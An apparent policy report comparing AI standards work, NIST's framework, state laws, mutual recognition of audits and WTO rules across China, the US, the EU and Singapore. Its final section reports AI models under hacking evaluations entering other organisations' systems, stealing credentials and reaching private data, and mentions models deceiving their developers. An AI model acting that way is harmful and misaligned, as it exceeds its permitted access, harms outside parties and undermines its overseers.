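| Approved as projects | AI in running smart cities; a guide to smart warehouses |
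| Proposals and early studies | Security when large models answer users' requests; interfaces for robots; control by eye movement |

The first row includes ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality framework, which ISO and IEC published in 2024. The predictive maintenance series belongs to IEC, so checking the 78 against ISO's catalogue alone would miss it. Projects can also fail or change before publication, and the regulator has not released a full list that would let outsiders count how many of the 78 are finished.

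The Chinese government plans to translate 78 national standards, on subjects such as agents and machine vision, into 12 languages. This figure is easy to confuse with the other 78 in the announcements, but these are Chinese documents in translation, and no international committee has voted on them. The first 15 have come out, with versions in English, Khmer and Lao.

China's regulator reports 155 Chinese expert registrations in SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. This figure counts an expert once for each registration, so the number of people may be much smaller. Two Chinese experts lead working groups, holding 40% of such posts, which implies five groups in all. That is a strong position for one country, though the American standards institute ANSI runs the committee's secretariat.

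Leading a project gives a country less power than it may seem to, because other members must approve the work. A new project in a committee of this size needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and at least five must promise experts. A draft international standard needs two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. China has one vote, the same as Singapore. But whoever proposes a standard usually writes the first outline and chooses the initial vocabulary, and the other members then spend much of their time amending that text instead of writing their own.

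### Did Europe adopt ISO/IEC 5259-4?

Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted this standard and that it had become an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance in the EU. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage the quality of data used for machine learning, from planning through labelling to evaluation. Lanyard could use it to decide who checks the CVs in its training data and what happens when they find errors.

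Fan does not say which body adopted the standard or when, and gives no European reference number. "Adopted" could mean two very different things. One is that CEN and CENELEC may have taken over the text as a European standard, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, in which case their catalogue would list it as EN ISO/IEC 5259-4. This is plausible because the two bodies have taken over other SC 42 texts unchanged, and it would be a real success for the Chinese experts who led the work.

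But following ISO/IEC 5259-4 gives a company no presumption that its data meet the AI Act's requirements unless the standard is cited in the Official Journal. Datasets were among the areas that still lacked a standard to support the Act when EN 18286 came out in July 2026. ISO/IEC 5259-4 might help a company prepare its technical file, and perhaps Fan meant no more than that, but "compliance assessment" will lead many readers to expect a legal status that the standard does not have.

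### Convergence or competition

China's work in the same committees as other countries can be read as convergence. The voting rules support this reading, because a standard that China proposes becomes international only if many other countries accept the text. For example, experts from 16 countries back the proposal on using AI to run smart cities. Once published, such a standard gives companies in Shanghai and Munich the same terms and methods, whoever wrote the first draft.

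The other reading is that China is competing to set the rules. The University of Turku comparison describes regulatory models as tools of geopolitical influence, citing the Brussels effect and American talk of dominance as well as China's digital projects in developing countries. Chinese officials give a more commercial motive. Sun Wei, of the market regulator, says that Chinese companies struggle with certification abroad because laws and standards differ, and that the translations are meant to help. American and European companies send experts to ISO for similar reasons, so a commercial motive alone does not make the activity hostile.

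Jens Eskelund, who has led the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, welcomes the fact that the EU and China both draft standards at ISO and IEC. But in *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine *China Today*, Eskelund warns that "activity is not the same as alignment" and that two parallel sets of AI standards would raise costs for business.

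The work at ISO and IEC looks mostly like convergence, but less of it concerns governance than the total of 78 projects suggests. Nearly two-thirds of the projects are for sectors such as cities and factories, and a guide to smart warehouses has little bearing on how governments control AI. The evidence for a parallel set of standards lies mostly outside ISO. China is translating its own national standards, has started joint AI standards projects with Laos and Cambodia, and has brought the subject into the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's plan for 2026 and 2027. If Cambodia built its rules on Chinese national standards, Lanyard could not rely on an ISO text to sell its chatbot there, and the rules would be fragmented even if every one of China's ISO projects succeeded.

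The best test so far is the guideline on handling risks in generative AI, which China has developed with several other countries. Xinhua calls it the world's first international standards proposal on governing generative AI. Jia Yijun, of the electronics standardisation institute, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that Chinese companies could cite it directly in product development, model testing, compliance and content review. Other members of SC 42 will probably look hardest at content review. They could accept a text that, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets each country decide which content is a risk. Chinese and American companies would then follow the same steps with different lists of forbidden output. A text that included China's own list would struggle to win two-thirds of the vote.

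## The NIST framework inside the United States

NIST cannot turn its guidance into tests that a chatbot has to pass, as China's internet regulator can, so its AI Risk Management Framework gains influence only when others choose to use it. Foreign agencies have mapped their own documents to the framework, and legislators in Colorado and Texas wrote it into their statutes. Since 2025, however, the White House has told NIST to rewrite the framework, and Colorado has passed a new law that doesn't mention it.

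The framework succeeded early partly because of how NIST wrote it. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes a request for information, several public drafts and multiple workshops before the framework's release in January 2023. Companies that had commented on the drafts could recognise their own practices in the result, and they had little to object to because it left them so much choice.

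*The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a summer 2026 conference presentation by the head of NIST's AI standards division, quotes companies praising the framework. IBM recommended that American diplomats use it "as a means of influencing AI policy alignment" with allies, and PepsiCo credited it with persuading allies to adopt governance models that fit American principles. The companies were writing to the White House about its AI policy, and NIST chose the quotations, so they are a poor measure of how many firms follow the framework. They do suggest that large companies wanted a flexible model that other governments might copy in place of something stricter.

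### An unfinished revision

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, recommends more than 90 actions. NIST (2026) reports in slides for its advisory committee that the plan names the agency in over 25 of them. One is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

In March 2026 those slides still listed the revised framework as a future product, and NIST appears not to have published any new text by early December. Deleting a few references would not take 16 months. Perhaps NIST is rewriting more than the plan asked for, especially because AI agents have come into use since 2023, or perhaps it is in no hurry.

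The effect on other countries depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. NIST could remove some phrases and leave the four functions unchanged, or it could drop GOVERN 3, the category on workforce diversity, and perhaps the entries on environmental impact, although environmental impact covers more than climate change. If NIST dropped GOVERN 3, every crosswalk with a row for it would pair a foreign requirement with a category that no longer exists.

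NIST is extending the framework while revising it. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which includes services such as power and water. A profile adapts the framework to one sector or technology, and this one is meant to point operators to specific risk management practices. A concept note comes before the first draft, so operators have nothing to follow yet, and NIST may have to adjust the profile once the main text changes. Even so, the planned profile suggests that NIST does not intend to abandon the framework.

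### From safety institute to standards centre

In June 2025 the government turned NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models and wrote guidance on them, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By March 2026 the centre had five stated aims:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of US AI
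- track strategic competition between the US and China on AI
- support the secure deployment of US AI
- protect US AI from adversaries

None of these mentions safety or harm to the public. The aim of shaping the international environment could help or hinder convergence. If CAISI persuaded other countries to accept a common method of testing models, American and foreign companies alike could test once and sell widely. But CAISI could also press governments to drop requirements that American companies dislike, and NIST doesn't say in the slides which approach it intends.

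The centre's work has changed less than its aims. It still tests models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and it has agreements with three frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also plans guidelines to help developers stop rivals from training on their models' output. These fit the aim of protecting US AI but would interest fewer foreign governments than the testing does.

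Its tests of Chinese models are a clearer break with shared norms. The Action Plan calls for research into whether these models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and CAISI has reported that DeepSeek's models advance the Party's narratives. A model that passes the Chinese regulator's test on political content is likely to do badly on the American one, and mapping one framework to another would not reconcile the two tests.

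The centre's position is also insecure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Unless Congress passes such a bill, a later administration could reorganise the centre as easily as this one did.

### Agents and zero drafts

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Schlenoff says it is needed because governance methods designed for older, predictive AI are "brittle" when applied to agents, and because no consensus standards for agents exist yet. The initiative has three parts. NIST convenes industry and looks for gaps that new standards should fill, while keeping a leading role on agents in international committees. It encourages open protocols that let agents from different companies work together.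 It also funds research on security and on how to establish an agent's identity.

If Lanyard's chatbot began applying for jobs on behalf of users, an employer's system would need to identify the person the chatbot represented and check whether it had permission to accept an interview. NIST published a concept paper on this identity problem in February and received more than 600 emails in response. It plans to summarize the feedback and then write a project description, so practical guidance is some way off. Singapore already has a framework for agents, and TC260 covers them in an appendix to its own framework. NIST has no finished equivalent that a crosswalk could map to either.

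NIST also uses what it calls "zero drafts" to get material to standards committees faster. It chooses a topic, collects public comments and writes a preliminary text. After further rounds of comments, it plans to hand the text to a standards body, which will follow its own procedure. By March 2026 NIST had published outlines of two drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models. It released the first full text, on public documentation, in July and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

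The pilot lets small companies and academics influence a text before it reaches a committee that they may not have time to join. It also gives the United States the advantage that China gains by proposing projects at ISO, though zero drafts, like those projects, succeed only if other countries find them useful. In its slides, NIST openly states its ambition for the US "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

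The framework could take a similar route. In text from 2024 on its website, NIST argues that incorporating the framework into international standards would make it more valuable to its users, and lists aligning it with ISO/IEC documents, including ISO/IEC 42001, as a priority. Schlenoff's slides still list a plan for global engagement on AI standards, so this ambition seems to have survived the change of administration. The crosswalks are its most visible result so far.

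If SC 42 incorporated part of the NIST framework into an international standard, that would go much further than a crosswalk. Europe and China could adopt the text without following an American agency. The text would also be harder for any one government to change. The White House can tell NIST to delete a topic, but it would need other countries' votes to delete it from an ISO standard.

### The framework as a legal defence

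A legislature can give a voluntary framework legal force by naming it in a statute and attaching a benefit to following it. Colorado did this in 2024 and Texas in 2025, but Colorado has since reversed its decision.

| | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's replacement, from January 2027 | Texas, since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework named | NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 together | None | NIST's generative AI profile |
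| Alternatives | Another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one the attorney general designates | None | Another nationally or internationally recognised framework |
| What else the company must show | That it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review | Not applicable | That it found the violation through an internal review |
| Benefit | A defence against the attorney general | None for following a framework | No liability |

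Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was more demanding than summaries of it suggest. To use its defence, Lanyard would have had to prove that it had found and cured the violation by one of the listed methods and otherwise complied with the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an accepted alternative. Following NIST or holding an ISO certificate was not enough. The defence applied only in cases that the attorney general brought, so it did not cover a suit by a rejected applicant under another law.

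Colorado's governor signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in May 2026. It names neither NIST nor ISO. Instead of the defence, companies get 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes. The attorney general need not offer this period if the violation can't be corrected, or if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires in 2030. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

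The new law covers Lanyard's ranking tool. Lanyard must tell employers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how to review its output. It must also warn them of significant updates. An employer that rejects someone with the tool's help has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The files Lanyard prepared under NIST's framework would make these documents easier to write, but the law would give Lanyard no credit for them.

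The law firm summary *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, from Shook, Hardy & Bacon, plays down the loss of the defence. That is fair, because legislators also removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the mandatory risk management programme. Most of the remaining duties concern notices and records, and a good risk management system is an odd defence against a charge of failing to send a notice. No company seems to have used the old defence either, since the attorney general had agreed to suspend enforcement while xAI's case was pending, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

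The Texas defence is in force but narrow. *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025) prohibits a few intentional acts, including building an AI system in order to discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that a tool shortlists fewer women does not by itself prove intent. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a problem before going to court, so the defence matters mainly when a violation can't be fixed.

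Suppose an engineer at Lanyard secretly tuned the tool, at a customer's request, to rank applicants over 55 lower, and an internal review discovered this after the jobs had gone to other people. If a court found a violation incurable, Lanyard could face a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for it. But Lanyard would escape liability if it substantially complied with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

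Lanyard would probably rely on another framework, since its tool ranks CVs and generates nothing. The statute doesn't limit the alternatives to American documents, so ISO/IEC 42001 should qualify. Compliance would also be easier to prove, because Lanyard could produce a certificate. But if Lanyard had learned of the engineer's work from a complaint or through testing, it would have the same protection without following any framework. The statute also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care, so Lanyard doesn't need to follow NIST to establish that either.

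Both states referred to the latest version of a NIST document, so if NIST rewrote the generative AI profile next year, the conditions for the Texas defence would change without a vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the law up to date, but it also means that a White House instruction to NIST could alter a defence under state law.

In legal terms, these clauses are probably the strongest interoperability the NIST framework has achieved. A Texas court has to consider work done under a framework that Texas did not write, while no court has to consider a crosswalk. The recognition is still much weaker than Europe's presumption of conformity, which applies before anything goes wrong. Singapore copied some of NIST's wording into its AI Verify checklist. This has no legal force, but it may have more practical effect, because every company that completes the checklist has to answer those questions.

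### One American framework or many

Colorado's change of course had several causes. The governor set up a working group on the act in October 2025, and legislators later adopted its proposal almost word for word. In December President Trump signed an executive order that singled out the Colorado law and told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant. Then xAI and the Justice Department sued. Skadden thinks the rewrite was likely a response to such pressure, which fits the timing but leaves out the governor's earlier working group. To the extent that the pressure worked, it helped remove a law that had given legal weight to the framework of NIST, a federal agency.

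No federal attempt to override state AI laws had become a statute by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts, starting with the executive order. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement under which federal rules would displace state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws. No court has settled the question, and companies still have to obey those laws.

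Congress has the authority to override state AI laws, but its proposals to do so have become narrower. A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden them for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not block general laws or rules for those who use AI. The Texas ban on intentional discrimination would probably survive, while Colorado's requirement that developers disclose known limitations looks more vulnerable.

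In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place, including those on frontier developers. For now the United States has one voluntary federal framework and many sets of binding state rules, and companies can't assume that following the framework satisfies any of those rules.

The Texas governor wrote in his signing message that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and that he was signing the state's AI bill because the outcome was unclear. Congress did not pass the ban.

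### Withdrawal or engagement under another name

On one reading, the United States is withdrawing from shared norms. The government removed "safety" from the institute's name and gave it goals related to competition and adoption. It told NIST to delete topics that still matter to other governments, including Singapore's. The vocabulary is diverging too. NIST's *Super intelligence*, the landing page for its AI work, was last updated on 30 September 2026 and now uses "super intelligence" where other countries would write AI. The centre's abbreviation has become CAISSI. NIST's definition of an AI system may well be unchanged, but shared terms are the most basic level of compatibility, and foreign laws and ISO standards all refer to AI.

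The other reading is that the technical work continues and only the labels have changed. There is a good deal of evidence for it from the second half of 2026 alone:

- In July NIST unveiled a platform that grades models on data they have not seen elsewhere, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported.
- In August it published a draft method that helps organisations design their own AI tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).
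- In October the company Scale AI released a benchmark for chemistry risks, its first through a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered.
- In November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

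Both readings are partly right. The evidence for American engagement is strongest on measurement, while the evidence for withdrawal is strongest on which harms deserve attention. Researchers in London or Singapore can use a good test even if the American government renames the office that wrote it, but technical cooperation does not settle disagreements over harms. If NIST published an excellent method for testing whether a model helps people make weapons, other governments could adopt it and still have no American partner for work on misinformation.

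The stated aims could also make cooperation harder even when the science is sound. A government that receives an American draft standard now has reason to wonder whether it is meant to make AI safer or to sell American AI. China's work at ISO raises the same suspicion, but ISO's voting rules offer some protection against either country using standards to promote its own industry. Guidelines that NIST publishes on its own don't go through such a vote, so foreign agencies would have to judge them on their technical merits.

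## Mutual recognition of AI audits and tests

Accepting a foreign laboratory's test results takes more trust than copying a foreign test method, because the government relies on a laboratory it doesn't supervise to judge whether a product is fit to sell. Governments willing to accept foreign results usually set out the terms in a mutual recognition agreement.

Under most mutual recognition agreements, each side recognises the other's testers but keeps its own rules. If Canada and the EU concluded one for AI, they would first list the laws it covered. Canada would then designate laboratories and certifiers on its territory that were competent to assess products under European law, the EU would do the same for Canadian law, and either side could challenge the other's choices. If a designated Toronto laboratory tested a product against European requirements, German authorities would have to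 treat its report like one from a Munich laboratory. The manufacturer would still have to meet both sets of rules, but it could do all its testing at home.

Under a few agreements, the two sides also accept each other's rules, so a product needs only one test. This saves far more work, but a government will agree to it only if it thinks the other side's requirements protect people about as well as its own.

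Other instruments look similar but involve weaker commitments. Here is what each would give Lanyard, the invented Canadian company whose tool ranks job applicants.

| Instrument | Who makes a commitment | What Lanyard gains abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Nobody | A quicker start on its paperwork |
| Adoption of the same standard | Standards bodies, which publish the same text | Familiar requirements, though a local auditor may check them again |
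| Accreditation arrangement | Accreditation bodies, which accept one another's accreditations | A certificate that foreign customers are more likely to trust |
| Mutual recognition agreement | Governments or their agencies | A report or label that the foreign authority has to accept |

### Does the accreditation arrangement cover ISO/IEC 42001?

The bodies that accredit certifiers and laboratories also evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the worldwide arrangement for certifiers, and a sister organisation ran the one for laboratories. A new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, replaced both organisations on 1 January 2026, according to its *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026).

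In its list of signatories, IAF (2025) defines the arrangement's two levels of recognition. A "main scope" covers a type of work, such as certifying management systems, and means that certificates are "equally reliable". The stronger level, a "sub-scope", covers a particular standard, such as the one on information security, and means that certificates are "equivalent". ISO/IEC 42001 needs its own sub-scope for its certificates to be recognized as equivalent.

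As of summer 2026 there appears to have been no worldwide sub-scope for AI. The forum's final resolutions (IAF, *GA Resolutions*) added anti-bribery systems, compliance systems and carbon footprints in 2025, but not AI. The new body, Global ACI, took over its members' scopes as they stood on 31 December (*Approved Resolutions*, 2025). The European group of accreditation bodies reported only two new worldwide sub-scopes in the first half of 2026, for a food wholesale scheme and carbon footprints (EA, 2026). Global ACI planned another general assembly for October 2026 and may have added AI there.

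Asia and the Pacific have moved faster. The regional group, APAC, covers AI management systems as a sub-scope of its own arrangement. Its list of endorsed standards, APAC (2025), includes ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors. But a sub-scope helps only the accreditation bodies that have passed an evaluation for it. The American body ANAB belongs to the group, and ANAB's *International Recognition* lists its recognised sub-scopes, which range from anti-bribery to medical devices but do not include AI.

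So the value of Lanyard's certificate depends on where Lanyard uses it. Canada accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, in 2025 (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). Singapore's accreditation council opened its own programme that February (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*). If both countries' accreditation bodies have passed the regional evaluation for AI, Singapore's must treat the accreditation behind Lanyard's certificate as equivalent to its own. In Germany, the certificate would have only the weaker backing of the main scope.

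The gap may be costing certifiers money. BSI (2026) announced that it obtained American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, although it already had British and Dutch accreditation. A large certifier might have done this even without the gap, because some customers prefer an accreditation mark they know. But the forum's stated reason for adding anti-bribery systems was that companies could enter several markets with "one accreditation and one certification" (IAF, 2025).

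Even a worldwide sub-scope would bind accreditation bodies, not governments. APAC's signatories promise to accept one another's results for their own purposes and to encourage others in their countries to accept them. A regulator that wants to go further has to write the arrangement into its rules. Global ACI's model clause for this calls for accreditation by a signatory "for the relevant standard and scope". If a regulator copied the clause into an AI law, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might well not meet the standard and scope requirement.

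The EU doesn't always rely on foreign accreditation, even in older fields. Its new levy on carbon-intensive imports requires independent verifiers to check the emissions from foreign factories. These verifiers can be based outside the EU, but according to EA they must get their accreditation from a body inside it. The EU could treat foreign AI auditors the same way.

### What exists for AI

The AI Act leaves room for agreements that recognise foreign assessors. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment by a "notified body", an organisation designated by a member state. Under Article 39, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, an assessment body from outside the EU may do the same work if the Union has concluded an agreement with its country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". It would assess systems against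 European law, so Article 39 does not provide for recognising foreign rules. Under the Act's preamble, the Commission should actively seek such agreements.

Article 39 is still in the consolidated text of July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 39*), but there appears to be no agreement that uses it, or any other agreement under which one jurisdiction accepts another's conformity assessment of AI. Article 39 would matter mainly to makers of certain biometric systems. An agreement wouldn't help Lanyard's ranking tool, because Lanyard assesses the tool itself and there is no outside report to recognise. It wouldn't help general-purpose models either, since the Act doesn't require a notified body to assess them.

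Mutual recognition may reach AI sooner through ordinary products. The EU and Canada's trade agreement has a protocol on accepting each other's test results for goods such as toys, electrical equipment and machinery. According to EA, the EU's new machinery rules will include provisions on AI-powered safety functions from 20 January 2027, and European accreditation bodies held a workshop on these provisions in May 2026. In principle, a Canadian body recognised for machinery could then assess a machine whose emergency stop depends on AI, if it had the skills and the EU and Canada agreed that the protocol covers such assessments.

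Singapore has gone furthest in putting AI into trade agreements, but the commitments are soft. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore signed with Chile and New Zealand in 2020 and South Korea later joined, the parties "endeavour" to promote ethical AI governance frameworks and to consider internationally recognised principles. Singapore has a similar agreement with Australia. A government could meet these commitments by publishing guidance, and none of them would require New Zealand to accept a Singaporean test report on Lanyard's tool.

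Singapore has also tried cross-border assurance. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the government agency behind AI Verify, ran a pilot that paired specialist testing firms, some foreign, with companies using generative AI. A pilot like this can show whether outside testers can usefully test another company's system. But the reports went to the participating companies, and no regulator had promised to act on them.

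### The precedent of Singapore's cybersecurity labels

Singapore has built working recognition for another kind of digital product, smart home devices. In 2020 its Cyber Security Agency launched a security label for products such as cameras, routers and light bulbs. *CSA Singapore Security Evaluation Services*, a page by the testing firm SGS, describes the label's four levels. Level 1 devices meet basic security requirements, Level 2 devices follow the principles of security by design, Level 3 devices have software with no known common vulnerabilities, and Level 4 devices resist common cyberattacks. By October 2025 more than 800 products had the label.

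Finland was Singapore's first partner in the mutual recognition of cybersecurity labels, under an arrangement that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore called a world first (Koh, *Speech by Mr David Koh*, 2021). Germany followed in October 2022 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore and Germany Sign Mutual Recognition Arrangement on Cybersecurity Labels*, 2022) and signed again two years later, on the same day as South Korea. The agency's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* lists the Singaporean level that the parties agreed was equivalent to each foreign label.

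| Partner's label | Matching Singaporean label | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's cybersecurity label | Level 3 and above | Ended on 1 August 2025 |
| Germany's IT security label | Level 2 and above | In force |
| South Korea's certificate, basic level | Level 3 and above | In force since 1 January 2025 |

A German company whose smart doorbell has a German cybersecurity label can get a Singaporean one without repeating the tests. It still has to apply, using the form for holders of foreign labels on the Singapore government portal GoBusiness, under *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT through Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. If the Singaporean label is Level 2, South Korea won't recognise it, because recognition there starts at Level 3. Each arrangement covers only two countries, so Singapore's partners don't automatically recognise one another's labels.

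Several conditions made these arrangements possible, and AI meets few of them.

Singapore, Finland and Germany agreed on tests before mutual recognition. All three drew on the same European standard for consumer devices, which has concrete requirements such as a ban on factory passwords shared by every unit. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a doorbell has a shared password, but they could reach opposite conclusions about bias in Lanyard's tool without either making a mistake, because they could choose different groups, measures of fairness and CVs. The European standards that might settle some of these choices are unfinished. Sartoretto makes the related point that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design and needs additional, testable criteria for higher-risk uses.

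The schemes also produce a definite result that another country can recognise, such as a Level 3 label. AI Verify has no pass mark, so a foreign authority would have no definite result to recognise.

Devices tend to change less than AI systems. Manufacturers update the software in a doorbell, but an update rarely changes what the doorbell is for. Lanyard may retrain its model every few months, and each version could rank people differently. An agreement on AI would have to settle how much a system can change before its report expires.

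Location matters less when testing devices than when testing AI systems. A weak password is as dangerous in Helsinki as in Singapore, but a tool that ranks Canadian job applicants fairly may undervalue German vocational qualifications because its training data included few of them. A good Canadian test would therefore be poor evidence about the tool's effects in Germany. This is probably the hardest obstacle to mutual recognition, and better test methods alone would not remove it. The two countries would also have to agree that tests include data from both.

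Comparable legal duties seem to matter less for mutual recognition than one might expect. Germany and Singapore could recognize each other's labels easily because the labels are largely voluntary, so neither government gave up control over what could be sold. But Singapore also has a memorandum with the United Kingdom, where security rules for smart devices are law. Products that comply with the British law get a simplified route to a Level 1 label, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*. Governments can therefore connect a voluntary scheme to a binding one, at least at the lowest level, where the requirements are few and simple.

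A bigger problem is that individual EU countries cannot sign recognition agreements for high-risk AI. Finland and Germany could make their own arrangements with Singapore because they were running national label schemes, but the EU sets the rules for high-risk AI. Singapore's cybersecurity agency would therefore need an agreement with the EU as a whole, which involves more governments and takes longer.

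Finland's departure shows how easily recognition can lapse. Its transport and communications agency closed the national label scheme, which left Singapore with nothing to recognise, and the arrangement ended the same summer, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. Finland may have given up its voluntary label because it would have had less to add once the EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security requirements on digital products across the Union from December 2027. Recognition has continued to spread elsewhere, and Japan has since joined, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*. Japan is the fifth country by the article's count, which still includes Finland.

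### The pressure from trade law

All four jurisdictions belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and are bound by its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which encourages mutual recognition but does not require it. Under Article 6, members accept foreign test results "whenever possible", but each member decides for itself whether the foreign procedure gives assurance equivalent to its own.

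The duty to use common standards is firmer. Article 2.4 applies to technical regulations, which are mandatory product requirements. A member that writes one must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis unless they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective such as protecting health or safety.

In the leading case on international standards, the EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species common in European waters, while an international food standard allowed sellers to use it for other species with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in its favor in 2002. It held that a rule that contradicts an international standard does not count as being based on it, but that the complaining country has to prove that the standard would have been effective and appropriate.

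If Canada brought a case on Lanyard's behalf, arguing that the EU should have used ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing its own quality management standard, EN 18286, the EU would probably first argue that Article 2.4 doesn't apply. The agreement covers products, and a ranking tool that employers rent online looks more like a service. EN 18286 is also voluntary.

Canada could answer with a later case, in which the Appellate Body treated the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna as a technical regulation although companies could sell tuna without it. The comparison is imperfect because American law offered no other way to make a claim about dolphin safety, while Lanyard may prove compliance without EN 18286. Canada would do better to rely on the agreement's code of practice for voluntary standards, which asks standards bodies to use international ones too. But the code expressly lets them depart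 from an international standard that gives insufficient protection.

Canada's best evidence on the merits would come from Europe. CEN had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001, so the EU could hardly call it unsound, and the annex matching the two texts suggests that much of ISO/IEC 42001 was usable. Canada could also cite medical devices, where an ISO standard with a supplement had been enough for Europe.

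The EU would repeat the Commission's reason for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001, which is that the standard serves a different purpose and leaves companies so much freedom that it can't ensure every high-risk system gets the procedures the Act requires. The EU could add that it used the international text where it fitted, since its own standard shares many definitions with ISO/IEC 42001.

The EU would probably win if Canada attacked the decision as a whole, because Canada would have to prove that a standard with no fixed thresholds protects job applicants well enough. Canada would have a better chance against a single clause that differs from the ISO text for no clear reason. The EU's weakest point is Article 40 of the AI Act, which calls for taking account of international standards that are "consistent with Union values". Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement has no exception for values as such, so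 the EU would have to show that each departure served a specific aim, such as preventing discrimination.

The same rule applies to China. Its labelling standard for AI-generated content is mandatory, so if ISO and IEC published an international standard on such labels, other members could ask why China had not used it. They could ask the same about American states' product rules for AI, because the agreement makes the federal government responsible for those rules.

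A formal case is unlikely to be quick or decisive. Governments usually raise such complaints first in the WTO's committee on technical barriers, where the other side has to explain its rules but nobody issues a ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Canada, the EU, China and Singapore have joined a substitute procedure for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not. If the United States won a case against the EU's AI standards, the EU could therefore appeal to the Appellate Body and leave the ruling without legal force.

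## One frontier AI incident under different rules

A company whose AI model causes a serious incident may have only days or hours to report it. These reporting rules faced their first major test in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking ability had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models under test had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September.

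Both companies reported stolen credentials and access to private data, but neither reported any injuries. Whether they also had to tell a regulator depends on how each law defines a reportable incident and whether it covers models that a company is still testing.

| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California | Operators of networks in China |
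| Trigger | Serious incidents, including cyberattacks | Death, injury, catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer | As in California | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of damage |
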